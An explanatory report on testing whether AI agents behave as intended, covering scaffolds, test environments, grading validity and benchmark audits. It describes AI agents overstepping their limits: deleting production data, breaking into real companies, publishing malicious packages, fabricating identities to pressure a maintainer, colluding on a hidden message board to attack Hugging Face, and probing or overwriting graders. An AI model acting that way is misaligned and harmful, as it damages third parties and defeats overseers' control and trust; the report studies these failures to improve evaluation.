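# What current tests can and cannot show about whether AI agents behave as intended

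## What it means to test an agent's behaviour

A language model is the kind of program that produces the text in a chatbot. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The software performs the action, and the model reads the result before choosing again, until it stops or is interrupted. Companies sell agents that write code, answer customers, search the web and administer computers. Testing an agent's behaviour means finding out whether it does what the people responsible for it wanted, and whether it does anything else. This is different from testing how hard a task it can complete.

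*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent" and sorted the literature by five properties, including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. *Transect* (2026), a paper on recording long test runs, separates the model (a fixed set of numerical weights), the agent (a model with tools in an environment) and the system (the agent plus the monitors, filters and other agents around it).

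### The agent, the scaffold and the run

The scaffold, which many authors call the harness, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the end. The transcript is the record of a run's messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, the model's written reasoning.

Suppose that an administrator has a server with a 500-gigabyte disk, 96 per cent full. She asks an agent to bring usage below 80 per cent so that the nightly backup can run. The agent has one tool, a shell, which executes typed commands. A run might go like this:

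1. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a description of the shell.
2. The model requests a list of the largest folders. The scaffold runs the command and returns the list, which includes 12 gigabytes of cached installation files, 30 gigabytes of old logs and a 70-gigabyte folder with the name "exports_old".
3. The model requests the deletion of the cache and the old logs. Usage falls to 88 per cent.
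4. The model checks when anyone last changed "exports_old", finds that it was 14 months ago, and requests its deletion. Usage falls to 74 per cent.
5. The model writes a closing message: it has removed unneeded files and the disk is at 74 per cent.

A program that checks only how full the disk is would pass this run. But "exports_old" held the company's only copy of its old invoices, and the administrator would have wanted the agent to stop at 88 per cent and ask.

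The server is invented, but real agents have made similar mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists further incidents, including one in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

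The scaffold contributes to many such failures. Zhong and colleagues counted the model as a cause in 168 of the 290 reports and the scaffold in 218, with many reports in both groups. Scaffolds differ in what they permit. The coding product Cursor lets its built-in file tools reach outside the project folder, while Google's Gemini CLI does not. Scaffolds also differ in what they keep in memory. In 28 reports, an instruction had dropped out of the text the model receives, typically because the scaffold had condensed a long session. A better model would not have helped, because it would not have received the instruction either. A test result therefore applies to a model and a scaffold together, as the AI developer Anthropic also notes in its guide to agent testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and the same model needs a new test when it is used in a different scaffold.

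### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

An agent's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do, under stated conditions, when it is free to choose. For example, an agent needs capability to find and delete 70 gigabytes of files. Whether it deletes a folder that nobody mentioned or asks first is a matter of propensity, and a high capability score does not predict which it will do.

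The two also relate to success in different ways. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they replace the single threshold with a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

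P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only between the limits. If θ stands for caution, an agent with too little of it deletes the invoices, and an agent with too much will not clear the cache without a signature for every file. A test that contains only situations calling for restraint cannot tell a careful agent from a useless one.

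Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied the model to six families of language models, which they pushed towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone. The questions they designed for this were easy and multiple-choice, so the result shows that a propensity can be measured in a model's answers, but not that it can be measured in an agent with a working shell. They also criticise existing propensity tests for asking models what they would do in situations without consequences, and for confusing propensity with capability. A test would confuse the two if it credited an agent with restraint for leaving the invoices alone when the agent had never found the folder.

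### Evaluations, red-team exercises and audits

In an evaluation, testers give an agent tasks under documented conditions and count what it does. The result is usually a rate. For example, the agent might delete "exports_old" in 30 of 200 runs of the disk task. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from risk assessment, in which an organisation decides which harms matter and what it will not accept. Testers need that decision to know which harms to look for, such as lost invoices.

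In a red-team exercise, testers deliberately search for failures, changing the scenario after each attempt until something goes wrong. They might claim, in a note left on the server, that every folder with "old" in its name is safe to delete. A single failure proves that the agent can fail in that way, but the number of failures is a poor guide to how often they would happen in ordinary use, because the testers went looking for the worst cases.

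An audit examines whether the evidence supports a claim, and the auditor is usually from outside the team that made the claim. An auditor of the disk agent would ask whether the scaffold in the test matches the one on the live server, who gave the agent permission to delete, and whether the logs are complete. Developers also use "audit" for something closer to red-teaming. Anthropic's "alignment auditing agents", for example, are models that stress-test other models through long adversarial conversations.

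### Why tests made for chatbots carry over badly

One can test a chatbot by sending it questions and comparing each answer with a key. Several steps of this procedure do not work for agents.

Agents change the systems they work in. Zhong and colleagues found permanent loss, total or partial, in 40 per cent of the reports where they could establish whether the user recovered from the harm. The changes also spoil later runs of the same test. Anthropic saw its Claude models gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history of code changes left by earlier runs. El Filali and Bedar therefore want testers to wipe and rebuild the environment before every run.

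Errors also carry over into later steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and the steps are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37 times in 100. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, suggests that the chance of an error-free run falls faster than this calculation predicts, because most agents are poor at detecting and undoing early mistakes.

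A test also needs an answer key, but an agent could get the disk below 80 per cent in many ways, such as by compressing the logs or moving "exports_old" to another machine. Anthropic advises testers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. Its Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result. The advice is sensible for measuring capability but risky for measuring behaviour, because it would pass the run that destroyed the invoices. The airline might also object to the use of the loophole. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, says that evaluators must examine the whole run, partly to see whether the agent took shortcuts.

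For example, in *InfraBench* (2026), a set of server-repair tasks, a review of action logs from 515 runs found 22 actions that probed the grading software and three destructive file operations. One agent deleted live data from the database it was supposed to repair. These counts don't show how often agents do this, because logs were missing for some runs and the reviewers analysed only what an initial screening had flagged. Separate checks of the servers' final state exposed other problems without needing the review of actions.

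### The four inferences

Suppose now that a developer declares the disk agent fit for use because it made no unintended deletion in 200 test runs. An unintended action is one that the person or organisation responsible for the agent did not authorise and would not have approved. The declaration depends on four inferences, and so does every other conclusion from an agent evaluation:

- from the transcript to what happened on the server
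- from what happened to whether anyone intended it
- from the runs in the sample to a rate
- from the test to use.

The agent's own closing message is the weakest evidence of what happened. In 68 per cent of the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The message can also make a correct run look like a failure. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*, a Japanese trade-press article, describes how Google first had a language model grade its coding agents on their final answers. In a test with 11 kinds of prompt, the grader failed three runs that had met the criteria. An agent clearing out unneeded cloud resources, for instance, might check a command's syntax as required and then not mention it. Reading the tool calls solves that problem, but the text of a command does not reveal all its effects. A routine command to build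 a program can set off a hidden script that copies the user's access keys. On the disk server, the transcript records the deletion of "exports_old" but not that no other copy existed.

Judging whether a deletion was intended means considering what people wanted as well as which files were deleted. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, reviewers consider whether such an action was necessary or reasonable for the user's request, and whether it was precise, with no unintended side effects. Clearing the cache meets both criteria. For "exports_old", one reviewer could say that the agent had no other way to reach the target, and another that the request covered only files of no value. Reviewers cannot settle this from the transcript, because the answer depends on what the administrator would have approved.

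The cause of a loss also matters. Zhong and colleagues found 50 reports in which the model widened the scope of its task and 27 in which it used a tool incorrectly, for example when badly placed quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive. Both kinds of failure may cause the same loss, but a misplaced quotation mark is weak evidence that a model tends to exceed its instructions.

Testers need to measure a rate because the same agent, given the same task, behaves differently from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of runs will succeed at least once in three attempts 98 per cent of the time, but in all three only 42 per cent of the time. Developers can truthfully report either figure. Unintended actions may be rare, so a short test can miss them. If an agent deletes the invoices in one run out of 100, a tester who stops after 20 runs has an 82 per cent chance of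 never seeing it happen. Better models do not remove the variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Public incident reports cannot supply a rate either, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for the 290 bad ones.

A deployed agent meets conditions that the tester could not list in advance, such as other folders, other users and vaguer instructions on a live server. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent's propensity, or what it tends to do, depends on the conditions of deployment, so test results become outdated when those conditions change. The less a deployer knows about the conditions, the more it has to rely on tests of capability, which measure what the agent could do. The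 International AI Safety Report calls the difference between test results and real-world performance the evaluation gap.

### How mature the methods are

At a workshop in October 2025, the Brookings Institution, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, discussed these problems with more than 40 experts from government, universities, civil society and industry. The workshop's report, *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, April 2026), places the field at a "Wright Brothers" stage, in which demonstrations under controlled conditions are impressive but reliability is far too low for sustained use.

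They complain that a single accuracy score hides the variation between runs, that test tasks end up in training data, and that developers tune their systems to the tests. They also say that most tests cover minutes or hours, although agents may work for a week at a time within a few years, and that simulated users are poor substitutes for people. Tabassi and colleagues add that if test performance does not reliably predict behaviour in use, what evidence would support certifying any agent remains an open problem. The report summarises a discussion and contains no measurements, so its claims rest on the participants' judgement.

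Organisations that run the tests also describe the field as new. Anthropic calls agent evaluation "nascent", and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, said an international joint exercise concentrated on method rather than results because of the "nascency of agentic testing". Chen and colleagues add that the tools for inspecting transcripts need evaluation themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the investigators used other agents to search the records for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this method has limits and biases.

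Albayaydh and colleagues are more hopeful, though they accept that several of the most cited benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, needed large corrections. One re-analysis of SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, corrected for leaked solutions and weak checks, and an agent's success rate fell from about 12.5 to about 4 per cent. Another strengthened the checks, which changed the leaderboard rankings in roughly 25 to 41 per cent of cases. But researchers in the field found and published these errors, and others have since built shared infrastructure such as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers more than 21,000 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Albayaydh and colleagues see this as a sign of a "self-correcting and maturing evaluation culture", although they think its measurements still lag behind the agents.

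That is a fair reading of how the field scores completed tasks, but it is harder to extend to behaviour. Only two of the 27 papers in the synthesis deal primarily with safety and security, and the synthesis reports no outside re-examination of either like the one SWE-bench received. One of the two, ToolEmu, looked for dangerous actions by agents in simulated settings. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8 per cent of the failures it identified.

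## Building the environment an agent is tested in

The environment of a test is everything the agent can act on during a run, such as files, programs, websites and people, whether real or imitated. ToolEmu imitated its tools with a second language model, which made up a plausible result whenever the agent called one. Testers can also write small programs that stand in for real services, install real software on an isolated machine, or connect the agent to live systems. A more realistic environment lets the tester observe more kinds of behaviour, but it is harder to restore to its starting state and more likely to let an agent do harm.

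### From imitated tools to live systems

Imitated tools are quick to set up because nobody has to build the situation being tested. To test the disk-clearing agent this way, a tester would write a description of the server, and the second model would invent the folder listing, the file dates and the response to each command. The tester learns which action the agent chooses but not what that action would have done, because the only side effects are those the second model writes in. Deleting "exports_old" would look harmless unless the description mentioned that no other copy existed.

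The invented results also differ from run to run, which was a problem for the joint exercise that public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission carried out in 2025. One part tested in nine languages whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Some of the public test sets it drew on used a language model to imitate tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*) replaced the imitated tools with hand-written ones so that agents would face the same conditions in every language.

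A hand-written tool of this kind is a mock service, a short program that returns a plausible reply without carrying out the action. A mock email tool, for example, records the message and reports that it was sent. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a collection of about 1,200 tools for 1,500 tasks. In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password. The tester can see whether the agent posts it, leaves it out or asks the user, and no real password can leak.

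However, an agent with mock services can misbehave only in ways that somebody has written a tool for. Seah and colleagues took some tasks from a test of browser agents and replaced the websites with tools, so an agent could no longer follow a link to a page nobody had planned for. UK AISI says that realistic tools cause fewer errors and may make a model less likely to detect that it is in a simulation.

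Running real software in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, again allows agents to act in ways the testers did not plan. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, agents had one tool for running shell commands and another for running Python programs. Seah and colleagues report that when testers withdrew one tool but left the underlying software on the machine, agents without the Python tool started Python from the shell, and agents without the shell tool ran shell commands from inside Python. Nobody had scripted these workarounds. A sandbox also lets the tester inspect the machine afterwards and compare its state with the transcript. But it contains no people or companies from outside the test, so the agent cannot deceive or harm them.

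On live systems, the people an agent contacts may reply, refuse or report it. The tester cannot repeat such a run under the same conditions, because websites change and a person who has turned down one suspicious request will be warier of the next. She also cannot let a harmful action continue, so she won't see how far the agent would have gone.

### Resets and simulated users

Testers usually reset an environment by loading a saved copy of the machine, which restores only what they control. In tests by UK AISI in July 2026, an agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub. The messages contained instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created there, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the test machines would not have removed the messages, accounts or files. When runs leave material for each other, they are no longer separate attempts, and a rate calculated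 as if they were could be misleading.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person who set the task. Its instructions describe what this person wants and knows. In the disk task, it could play the administrator, told to refuse if the agent asks to delete "exports_old" but not to bring the folder up itself. The tester can then see whether the agent asks and whether it obeys the answer.

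The fraud and leakage tests could show only the first of these. An agent could either call a tool or return a final output to the user, so asking a question ended the run. Human reviewers counted a sensible request for clarification as a pass, but the tests did not show what the agent would have done next. A second model could simulate the user and reply, but it would make mistakes too. If it approved a deletion that the real administrator would have refused, the test would wrongly record the deletion as authorised. If the simulated user always answered at once, the test also could not show what an agent does when the administrator is unavailable.

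### Limits and faults in the joint cyber exercise

The main purpose of the cybersecurity part was to find out how much a test's set-up affects its result. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models, labelled Model E and Model F, on two collections of practice tasks, Cybench and Intercode. In each task the agent had to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text, the "flag". It had ten attempts, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes). The testers then varied the settings.

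A token limit that is too low cuts off runs that would have succeeded, but raising the limit does not always help. Model E reached the limit on about 81 per cent of the Cybench tasks it failed, compared with 19 per cent for Model F, yet doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. Seah and colleagues found that Model E used many of its tokens repeating itself. In 55 per cent of its runs it repeated a reasoning step almost word for word, compared with under 4 per cent for Model F, which tended to end its attempts early. Both models reached the point of diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. UK AISI cautions that a more capable model might make better use of a higher limit, and advises testers to compare success rates at several limits before choosing one.

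This advice suits a test of capability, but a test of behaviour may need a much higher limit, because unintended actions can come late in a run. In 2026, agents in tests by the contractor Irregular attacked real systems that were not part of the test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the attacks came "often hundreds of turns in", and according to Anthropic, the runs involving its models lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A limit high enough to leave the success rate unchanged could still have ended those runs before the attacks began. Limits on running time have the same effect, and they also penalise an agent whose tools respond slowly.

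The other settings had smaller or less certain effects. Success rates fell slightly when testers withdrew a tool, but the agents used many more tokens to work around its absence. On Intercode, withdrawing the Python tool raised Model F's token use by 372 million, or 120 times its baseline, and Model E's by 604 million, or 13 times its baseline. Adding a worked example to the prompt lowered Model F's success rate on Intercode from 56.5 to 50.8 per cent. The exercise's full report describes Model E as the more sensitive of the two models to temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, but UK AISI's summary describes Model F as the more sensitive.

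Faults in the environment can make an agent look less capable than it is. Models E and F encountered bugs in the virtual machine, the simulated computer they worked on, in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the bugs did not necessarily cause the failures. UK AISI concludes that the bugs may have lowered success rates, but that more capable models would probably have completed the tasks anyway.

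The testers also had a language model scan the Intercode transcripts for problems. It flagged failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but in very few easy ones. Missing programs showed a similar pattern. The testers had defined a hard task as one with a success rate below half, so some tasks may have counted as hard mainly because something was missing from the machine. The scan also found agents trying to open files that were absent, damaged or in the wrong format in about half of all runs. Agents probably caused some of these errors themselves, since Seah and colleagues list confusion about file locations as a common reason for failure.

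UK AISI recommends checking that every task is possible and considering whether to exclude results from tasks with repeated faults. Excluding them makes sense when testing what an agent can do, but a broken task can be among the most informative for learning what an agent tends to do, because it shows how the agent reacts when it can't complete the task as intended. In the 2026 incidents, some agents in that position looked for a way to complete the task outside the test environment.

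### The UK AISI tests of July 2026

To find out how much damage an attacker could do with a model, testers switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and give the model the tools an attacker would have. This also makes the test dangerous. UK AISI gave its agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking attempts.

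UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems.

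The institute names several contributing causes:

- The agents were persistent. They kept searching for a way to complete a difficult task, and some of the routes they found involved deceiving people.
- In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope.
- Internet access was open, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the runs as they happened. The security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine through its general monitoring.
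- The instructions did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, or to refrain from using the open internet in this way.

OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. The prompt left out what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed. UK AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to transgress, but some agents did so even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. All the runs had open internet access, so there were no runs without it for comparison. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges when the incident happened, and an experiment on the causes would have varied the prompt and the internet access separately.

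Its three lessons concern control of the environment. Evaluators should have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. They should monitor runs in real time and be able to block actions outside the scope. They should also design each evaluation assuming that a capable model may exceed its remit, so they should limit in advance what it could do and check that the intended solution works. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute had made the changes and could resume most evaluations.

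### The misconfigured Irregular tests

Irregular runs security tests for several AI developers, and some of its practice environments had internet access that neither it nor its customers knew about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had led to break-ins at three organisations. The agents had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Anthropic has since revised its first account of a separate problem, which is what the agents believed about their targets.

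In four of the six runs, an agent had difficulty reaching its simulated target and then found a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, an agent published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth run, an agent that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

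Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. OpenAI's models had also attacked the company whose name matched. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* describes a break-in by Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 after a configuration error by the same contractor.

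Irregular normally checks that an invented company name is not in use, but it missed the matching name in this case because it overlooked a little-known website. A name that was unused when the designers chose it may also be taken after the test is built, since anyone can register a new web address at any time. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run.

Irregular also explains why its monitoring did not catch the problem. The agents were supposed to carry out attacks, so conventional security software flagged most of their legitimate work. A useful monitor would have to distinguish the exercise's targets from other systems. Manual review alone could not cover the volume of logs, and customers typically wanted results within 48 to 72 hours.

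The contractor, Irregular, argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. This is a reasonable argument about capability, but it does not justify internet access in these tests, whose prompts ruled it out. According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off access entirely until it has a new process for containing models. It has also described the disclosures as one underlying issue. The Record quotes an expert who objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The objection is correct for test design, because fixing the company name would have prevented the attacks on that company but not the malicious package, whereas cutting off internet access would have prevented both.

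### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. The company had tried to isolate its agents. OpenAI (2026) says they had no direct internet access and could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service. The company ran the models without its production classifiers to measure their full capability. The agents got through the internal service to the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

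OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent six days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

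Impossible tasks also played a large part in this. According to METR, the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible as specified because the weakness could not be exploited, which ExploitGym's designers had not intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, although a task that no model has solved is not necessarily impossible. OpenAI also reports that its agents rarely gave up, and that those driving the incident used a very large amount of reasoning.

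METR's evidence is unusually detailed. Its investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. But some activity was missing from the records, and much of the analysis was done by AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted. The investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents during training.

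Those earlier incidents matter for test design because they gave OpenAI a chance to stop. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced an alert on 27 June to such activity and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the company rebuilt the internal service after an outage, erasing the messages. Testing resumed, and the agents soon set up another board. The rebuild had restored a clean starting state without removing the conditions that led to the problem.

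### Keeping some realism without live access

Testers can reproduce part of an incident in a closed environment. After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic built a practice task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of cases, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A sandbox can therefore bring out such behaviour without putting a real company at risk. But Anthropic built the task after it knew what to look for, and it had not anticipated the incidents in its tests before release. The company is also cautious about how far simulation results apply to the real world.

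When a test needs some network access, the environment can restrict it to named destinations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that three US government agencies recommended this in October 2026, as part of ten voluntary practices. They also recommended using each machine only once where possible, and planting decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes out of bounds. Before agents restart after an incident, the operator should confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. These measures would have addressed several of the failures described here, but nobody has published evidence of how well they work against agents like those at OpenAI.

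### Whether permissive tests represent released products

The developers have replied that such tests show little about how their products behave. OpenAI describes the lowered safeguards as a way to measure underlying capability, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments". Anthropic said in its first report that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in the Irregular tests. It checked this in a later assessment and found that the cyber classifiers of its released model Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three main incidents, and that a separate filter in its coding product would have stopped two of them. UK AISI also says that its test conditions do not reflect how developers make these models available to the public.

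The reply is well supported as a statement about products. A customer's agent that tried to publish malicious code would probably run into a filter, and most customers do not ask for cyberattacks. The reply is less convincing as a statement about the models. Anthropic had removed external filters and monitoring for the Irregular tests but kept the models' safety training, so the runs do show how those models behaved under the conditions of the test. The OpenAI runs are harder to interpret because the company had reduced its models' tendency to refuse cyber requests, and the main model was a research prototype it never meant to release.

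Developers also use agents internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards and with access to sensitive systems. UK AISI warns that harm may come from this internal use as well as from public misuse. A permissive test can be close to the conditions in which these agents are used. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents in OpenAI's test turned back to the company's own network and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

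## Scoring whether the task was done

When a run ends, a grader decides whether the agent passed. The grader can be a program, a language model or a person. Most agent benchmarks use outcome scoring, in which the grader checks only the result. In the disk example, the program checked only how full the disk was.

### From the goal state to the pass mark

Designers first describe the goal state, the condition in which a successful agent would leave the environment. They then write a check that compares the result with it, and set a pass mark. In the disk task, the goal state is a disk less than 80 per cent full, the check is a command that reads the disk's usage, and the pass mark is one reading below 80 per cent.

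The check depends on the kind of result:

- Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code and compare what it does with what it should do.
- A database comparison suits tasks such as changing a booking. The grader compares the records after the run with those that a correct run would have left.
- An exact answer suits tasks with one right result, such as the hidden "flag" in Cybench.
- A rubric is a list of criteria for results that vary too much for the other checks. A person or a judge model, meaning a language model used as a grader, marks the result against it.

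SWE-bench, the set of real software faults, uses unit tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. Each problem comes from a fault that the developers of an open-source project have already repaired. The agent receives a description of the fault and the code as it was before the repair, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The other should pass before and after the change, which checks whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch must pass every test in both sets.

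### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two requirements for a score of this kind. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task claims to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Together they form a chain:

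has the ability ⇔ completes the task ⇔ passes the check.

A shortcut can let an agent complete a task without the ability the task is meant to test, and a fault in the environment can stop an agent that has that ability. The score can also be wrong if the check is lax enough to pass incorrect work or so strict that it fails correct work.

In 38 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing also passes this check, so a pass is not evidence of restraint. Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks, more than an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

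Zhu and colleagues turned the two requirements into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and added a third part on how to report results. Under the checklist, designers should clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and write a program that solves each task to prove it can be solved. They should also investigate odd patterns in trial runs, such as failures on easy tasks, which may be impossible, or success only on hard ones, which may have a shortcut. The checklist has separate items for each grading method. For example, designers who use a judge model should measure how often it agrees with people.

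The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They then used it to revise an eleventh, CVE-Bench. Where they could, they measured how far each fault distorted the scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline service) | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | An idle agent scores 38% |
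| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader accepts padded answers and some empty ones | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (its Chrome browser tasks) | Live websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
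| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | The grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5 points too high |

Most of these errors make the agent look more capable than it is. The OSWorld error does not, and it didn't require a mistake in the original design, because the websites changed afterwards.

Some later benchmarks follow the checklist. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve published machine-learning methods. They cannot see the data used for the final score. A separate agent computes that score with a standard program, and another inspects every run for attempts to game the score.

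### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI used their judgements to select 500 for SWE-benchVerified, with the aim of removing bad tests. In 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 of these problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

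That share applies only to the audited problems, which a model had often failed and which were therefore more likely to have faulty tests. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of all 500 in the benchmark. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems the tests were too narrow, requiring details of the original repair that the agent could not have known. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In 18.8 per cent the tests were too wide. In one case the original developers had repaired three faults at once, and the tests covered all three although the agent was told about only one.

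OpenAI also found a failure of task validity. The problems and their solutions are public, so they end up in training data, and a pass on a problem the model has seen is partly a test of memory. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce details of some original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced that setting.

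OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing the new benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249. Some tests were too strict, and some prompts were vague or misleading. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agent review in 4.1 per cent.

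By then the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, an agent that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 72.6 per cent, so the best agent must have passed some broken ones. Some broken tasks can be passed because their tests cover too little, but by either count there are too few of these to explain the whole excess. To pass the others, the agent had to meet a requirement that the prompt left out or contradicted, which it could do by guessing well, remembering the published solution, or looking it up.

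### Passing the tests and being good enough to use

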